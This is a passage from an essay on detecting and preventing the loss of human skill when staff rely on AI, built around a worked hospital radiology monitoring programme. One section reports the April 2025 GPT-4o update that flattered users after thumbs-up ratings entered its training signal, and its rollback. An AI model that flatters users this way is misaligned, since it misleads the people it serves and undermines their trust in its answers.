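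Those requirements include human oversight, so a provider could decide to check whether its customers' staff can still oversee the system. But Article 72 doesn't mention staff skill, and a company that sells software to a hospital rarely sees how well the doctors work without it. The hospital does see this, but the provider is the one required to run the monitoring system.

Amendments to the EU AI Act that took effect in July 2026 also delayed much of the timetable:

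| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2026 | Original deadline for a binding template for monitoring plans, which the amendments dropped |
| 2 September 2027 | New deadline for the European Commission's guidance, including a template |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements start for listed uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements start for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
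| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

Article 72 formally began to apply in August 2026, as the amendments did not postpone it, but it has little practical effect until the requirements it refers to also apply. Most systems already on the market when those requirements start to apply will be exempt unless their makers change the design significantly.

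Medical devices have a longer history of monitoring after sale. IPN's *MDCG 2025-10* summarises the EU guidance of December 2025, under which manufacturers should proactively collect data and use them to update the device's design, labelling and risk assessment. The AI Act lets makers of such devices add its requirements to their existing monitoring. This monitoring is a sound way to find a faulty device, but it is less likely to reveal that a reliable device has made its users worse at working without it.

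In the United States, Rao and colleagues' report imposes no duties. It covers only the AI system and whatever interacts with it directly, not wider social and economic trends. Someone could therefore follow every current rule and still not know whether staff were losing skill.

### A failure that appeared in days

Ordinary monitoring also missed a problem that developed much faster. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered its users. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, which weakened the main reward signal and earlier safeguards against excessive agreeableness.

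OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains why the company released the update anyway. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. The programmer Simon Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to favour the test results over those testers' judgement. According to the company's timeline, quoted in Willison (2025), OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday, three days after the update.

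User approval was a bad proxy here, but the harm was easy to see. Anyone could read a fawning reply and post it online, and OpenAI still had the previous model to restore. A doctor's skill can fade without any single diagnosis looking wrong, and the hospital can't undo the loss with a rollback. OpenAI has since added tests for flattery to its release process. These should catch a similar model sooner, but they only test what the model writes, so they can't show how months of use have changed its users.

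### How Google measured a slow change in its users

*Focusing on the Long-term* (2015), by Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang of Google, describes how the company measured such changes in search advertising. An extra advert on a results page can earn money the same day. But people who keep seeing irrelevant adverts may learn to ignore them ("ads blindness"), so each advert gradually earns less. Revenue is the metric, and people's willingness to look at adverts is the condition that supports it.

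Google ran a withdrawal test with random assignment. It split users into two groups and first showed both the same kind of adverts, to check that they behaved alike. Then, for months, one group saw something different, such as more adverts or worse ones. Finally, both groups went back to the same treatment. If one group now clicked less often, the difference had to come from what its members had learned, because both groups were seeing the same kind of adverts again.

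In the last stage, users start to unlearn their habits as soon as the treatment ends, so Google also used a second method. Each day it showed the changed page to a fresh random sample of users who normally saw the ordinary one, and compared them with the group that had been seeing the changed page all along. Both groups saw the same page that day, but only the second had had time to learn from it, so Google could follow the learning as it happened.

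The researchers found that people clicked less after seeing poor adverts and more after seeing good ones. The effect depended on how relevant the adverts were and the quality of the pages they linked to. A short-term test could therefore have favoured the wrong design. For example, if extra adverts immediately raised revenue by 5% but users learned to click 7% less, the company would eventually lose about 2% of its revenue.

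Google responded to the results by giving quality more weight in the auction that decides which adverts appear and by halving the number of adverts on its mobile search pages. The researchers concluded that showing fewer adverts could leave long-term revenue unchanged or raise it.

Google's experiments are good evidence that an organisation can measure a slow loss and act on it before the metric falls. Outsiders can't check the data, though, and the method probably underestimates learning, because anyone who deletes their cookies looks like a new user. Google also had two advantages that most employers lack. It could experiment on millions of people at little cost, and it would have borne the lost revenue itself.

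### A programme for one hospital

A hospital can adapt this method for its own staff. Suppose 40 doctors at a hospital are about to start reading chest scans with an AI that marks possible tumours.

The hospital should begin by listing the supports, meaning whatever it would need if the AI failed, gave a wrong answer or met an unusual patient. It should add the ability to explain decisions, since each successful delegation, as Yao warns, can remove another chance to practise. The list might look like this:

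| Support | Test | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Reading scans without AI | Archived scans with known diagnoses | Every 3 months |
| Catching the AI's mistakes | Archived cases that the AI got wrong, mixed with ones it got right | Every 3 months |
| Explaining decisions | A colleague asks about a random sample of recent approvals | Monthly |
| Coping with an outage | A half-day exercise | Every 6 months |
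| Training new specialists | Separate scores for doctors who trained after the AI arrived | Yearly |

A software team could use the same list with different tests. Its developers might repair faults planted in a copy of their system, first with AI and then without it, or review AI-written code that contains a known flaw.

Next, the hospital needs to collect baselines before it starts using the AI. It should run each skill test at least twice, because scores may rise on the second attempt simply from familiarity with the test. A hospital that already uses AI can't collect these baselines, but it can start recording scores now and watch for any further decline.

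The hospital also needs a comparison group. It could give the AI to a random half of the doctors first and to the others a year later, and test everyone throughout. Since doctors differ in skill anyway, it should compare how much each group's scores change from its own baseline.

### Practising without the AI

Airlines have faced the same problem. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sent them a safety alert after flight data showed an increase in manual handling errors. The FAA warned that constant use of automation could leave pilots less able to recover quickly when something went wrong. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload was low and to include manual flying in training.

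The FAA's alert was only a recommendation, and in 2016 the US transport department's inspector general reported that the agency could not determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. A hospital that copies the policy should therefore also record how often its staff practise working without the AI.

In a small simulator study in 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots and found that their hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly intact. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was and working out what to do next without the computer. If doctors are similar, their practice exercises should include deciding how to investigate an unclear scan as well as finding tumours.

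Kellogg and colleagues also recommend regular practice without AI, because all the other monitoring is of limited use if nobody can take over a faulty model's work. A hospital, for example, might discover that its AI has become unreliable but be unable to switch it off because the staff can't manage without it.

Some staff have already invented their own exercises. One cancer specialist in the study by Ehsan and colleagues outlined organs by hand once a week and recorded it as quality assurance for the AI. In the study's later workshops, hospital staff proposed monthly planning sessions without AI, and software developers proposed rewriting a tax rule from scratch each month. These workshops included only 7 hospital staff and 10 software professionals, who worked through imagined scenarios. Nobody has shown that one session a month is enough to maintain a skill.

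The hospital could test this by randomly assigning half the doctors to weekly practice and the other half to monthly practice.

### Numbers for one indicator

For the first test in the table, each doctor could read 40 archived scans without AI every three months. Half the scans would contain a tumour, and the hospital would draw a different random set for each doctor from a large bank. Together the doctors would then read 800 scans with tumours. If they find 80% of the tumours, the standard error of the department's score is

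√(0.8 × 0.2 / 800) = 0.014

or 1.4 percentage points, assuming that errors on different readings are independent.

Suppose the hospital decides that doctors must be able to find at least 75% of tumours unaided. It should set its warning level a little above that. For example, any score below 77% could lead to a second test, with new scans, within a month, and a second score below 77% could set off an alarm.

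| True detection rate | Chance that a quarterly test leads to a retest | Chance that both scores are below 77% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.7% | 0.03% |
| 77% | 50% | 25% |
| 75% | 90% | 82% |

If the doctors' skill stays at 80%, the hospital has a 29% chance of running at least one unnecessary retest in five years, but less than a 1% chance of a false alarm. If their skill falls by one point a year, the chance that the alarm has gone off is about 60% after three years and more than 95% after four, when the doctors would still be finding 76% of tumours.

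A doctor could find every tumour by calling every scan suspicious, so the hospital also needs a limit on how many healthy scans a doctor wrongly flags. At three minutes a scan, the test takes each doctor eight hours a year, or 0.5% of a 1,600-hour working year. If the AI saves each doctor 5% of their time, the test uses up a tenth of the saving.

A test with archived scans may still miss a lapse in attention, because doctors concentrate harder when they know they are taking a test. Airport security avoids this problem by using software to insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays of real luggage. Screeners learn afterwards that the image was a test. A hospital could also add archived scans to the ordinary workload, as long as it removed them before anyone acted on the result.

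### Acting on the results

The hospital should decide in advance who will respond when a score crosses the limit, and how, because Texas City had many warnings that didn't lead anyone to change a budget. The medical director is probably a better choice than the head of the scanning department, whose targets the response may hurt. After an alarm, the hospital might double the time for unaided practice and set the AI to show its marks only after a doctor has recorded an opinion. If the score reached the floor, a second doctor could check all high-risk scans until it recovered.

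Ehsan and colleagues describe quicker responses to everyday warning signs. One doctor watches for instant approvals and, after approving three cases in a row without real thought, reviews the next without AI. Software developers can look for "zero-edit merges", where AI-written code enters the product without anyone changing it. An instant approval may be reasonable in an easy case, so these signs are better treated as a reason to check than as evidence of lost skill.

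The budget also needs protection, because managers short of time will usually cancel practice sessions before patient appointments. In one of the study's workshops, an administrator said that the board wanted productivity to rise by 20% while clinicians wanted quality. The hospital could fix the funding for five years and keep it outside the department's budget. It should also publish the share of practice sessions that the department cancels. If this share keeps rising, the department may be entering the capability trap, and the hospital would see this in the cancellations well before it did in the test scores.

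### When the model changes every few months

A five-year study of doctors' unaided skill can still be useful even if the AI model changes several times a year, because the test doesn't involve the model. The hospital can keep testing the same doctors with the same bank of scans whichever AI they use, and record the date of each new version. If scores start falling soon after an update, it can investigate that update first.

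The test of whether doctors catch the AI's mistakes has to change, because a newer model will make different mistakes, and a doctor who is good at spotting last year's may miss them. At each major update, the hospital should run the old and new sets of cases together for one round. Otherwise, if scores fell, it couldn't tell whether doctors had lost skill or the test had become harder, which is the problem the school district had when it switched tests. The hospital may not know when an update has happened, because vendors can change a model without telling their customers, as Kellogg and colleagues point out.

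Staff also change, and experienced doctors could keep the average score high for years while newcomers never learn to read a scan alone. The hospital should therefore report separate scores for doctors who trained before and after the AI arrived, and keep following people who move between its departments.

If the AI becomes so reliable that unaided reading adds nothing, the hospital should drop the test and spend the money elsewhere. It could review the list of supports once a year and record why it removes each one. Losing the skill would then at least be a deliberate decision, which someone could later check and reverse.

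### When everyone uses AI

A comparison group without AI can't last. Doctors will want the tool, and if it saves lives, the hospital would be wrong to withhold it from some patients for ten years. A staggered rollout provides a year or two of comparison at most, which is too short to detect the slowest losses.

Once all its doctors have the AI, the hospital can still compare those who practise unaided weekly with those who do so monthly, while all their patients benefit from the AI. With 20 doctors in each group, a year of quarterly tests could reliably detect a gap no smaller than about 4 percentage points. Detecting a smaller gap would take several hospitals working together. The comparison shows how much more frequent practice helps, but not how skilled the doctors would have been if AI had never arrived. The hospital would have to rely on its baselines to estimate that.

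### Gaming the new indicators

Doctors could share the archived scans used in the test if scores affected anyone's pay. Someone who knows that the software flags instant approvals can wait thirty seconds before clicking, and a developer can change a comment so that a merge doesn't count as having zero edits. Participants in the NIST workshops named Goodhart's law as a monitoring problem even where an organisation has balanced its incentives carefully.

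The usual precautions for an audit test would help, such as replacing some of the scans each year and not ranking doctors. In Ehsan and colleagues' study, only clinicians could see the record of who had made each decision, and the researchers kept it separate from performance data. If managers can't see individual results, however, they might not learn that a particular doctor has become unsafe. A senior colleague could see those results instead and arrange extra training, with a duty to report serious danger. Doctors would probably still prepare a little for a test of unaided reading, but they would do so by reading scans unaided, which is what the hospital wants.

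### Risk to patients and lost output

Working without AI could harm patients. In the pooled trials of colonoscopy, doctors found adenomas in a larger share of examinations with AI than without, a difference of 8 percentage points. If doctors at a hospital with the same results did one examination in 50 without AI, they would miss an adenoma in about 1.6 more patients per 1,000 examined. Even if this number is small, the hospital would need a very good reason to accept it, as well as patients' consent.

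It is safer for the doctor to read a scan and record an opinion before seeing the AI's marks. The patient benefits from both readings, and the hospital gets a record of the doctor's unaided judgement. Where this isn't possible, as in most emergencies, staff can practise on simulated cases.

The choice also affects how much working time is lost. Half a day a month of simulated practice takes 48 hours a year, more than half of the 80 hours that the AI saves each doctor. Doing real work without AI for half a day a month loses much less time, because the doctor still gets through most of the usual scans. If unaided reading is about 5% slower, the 48 hours of work would take two or three hours longer. A software team has a similar choice between artificial exercises and fixing some real bugs by hand. If the bugs aren't urgent, fixing them by hand takes less time away from the team's normal work.

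### False alarms

Each extra indicator adds another chance of a false alarm. With five indicators as reliable as the scan test, the hospital would have an 82% chance of at least one unnecessary retest in five years. Requiring a second low score keeps the chance of a full false alarm to about 3%. Managers who have investigated several false alarms may start to ignore real ones, so it is probably better to track a few supporting conditions well than to put twenty on a dashboard.

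The first response should also be harmless in case the warning is wrong, such as an extra month of practice. Withdrawing a useful AI from patients could do more harm than the lost skill. The calculation also leaves out errors that affect every doctor at once, such as a badly chosen set of scans. Retesting protects against these errors only if the second set of scans comes from a different source.

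### Who pays

The hospital would bear nearly all the cost, starting in the first month. Many of the benefits would come years later and go to other people. A doctor who keeps their skills may take them to another hospital, just as a newly trained beginner may, and future patients can't pay for today's practice sessions.

Vendors have little reason to fill the gap. A customer whose staff can't work without the product is less likely to stop buying it, so a vendor could lose money by helping prevent that dependence. One participant in the NIST workshops said customers had no incentive to pay for monitoring as an extra feature unless they already wanted it.

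Some organisations will keep their staff in practice anyway. A hospital that would have to close its emergency department during an outage has an immediate reason to do so, as does a bank whose payment system nobody could repair by hand. A company that expects to replace all its staff within two years has much less reason, and may be right to let their skills lapse if nobody else depends on those skills.

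Others who benefit could share the cost. An insurer that covers many hospitals against negligence claims would gain from fewer mistakes, wherever the doctors worked. Professional bodies could maintain a single bank of test scans for all hospitals to use, so that each wouldn't have to build its own. Kellogg and colleagues propose a "monitoring commons" for AI in healthcare, and it could record staff results as well as the models' errors.

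Regulators could also require every hospital to run the tests, so that none would lose out to a competitor that skipped them. The European Commission could take a cheaper first step through its template for monitoring plans, which is not due until September 2027. It could use the template to ask providers to list the staff skills their system depends on and explain how a customer can test them. The hospital would still have to pay for the testing, but it would know what to test before the AI arrived, in time to take a baseline.
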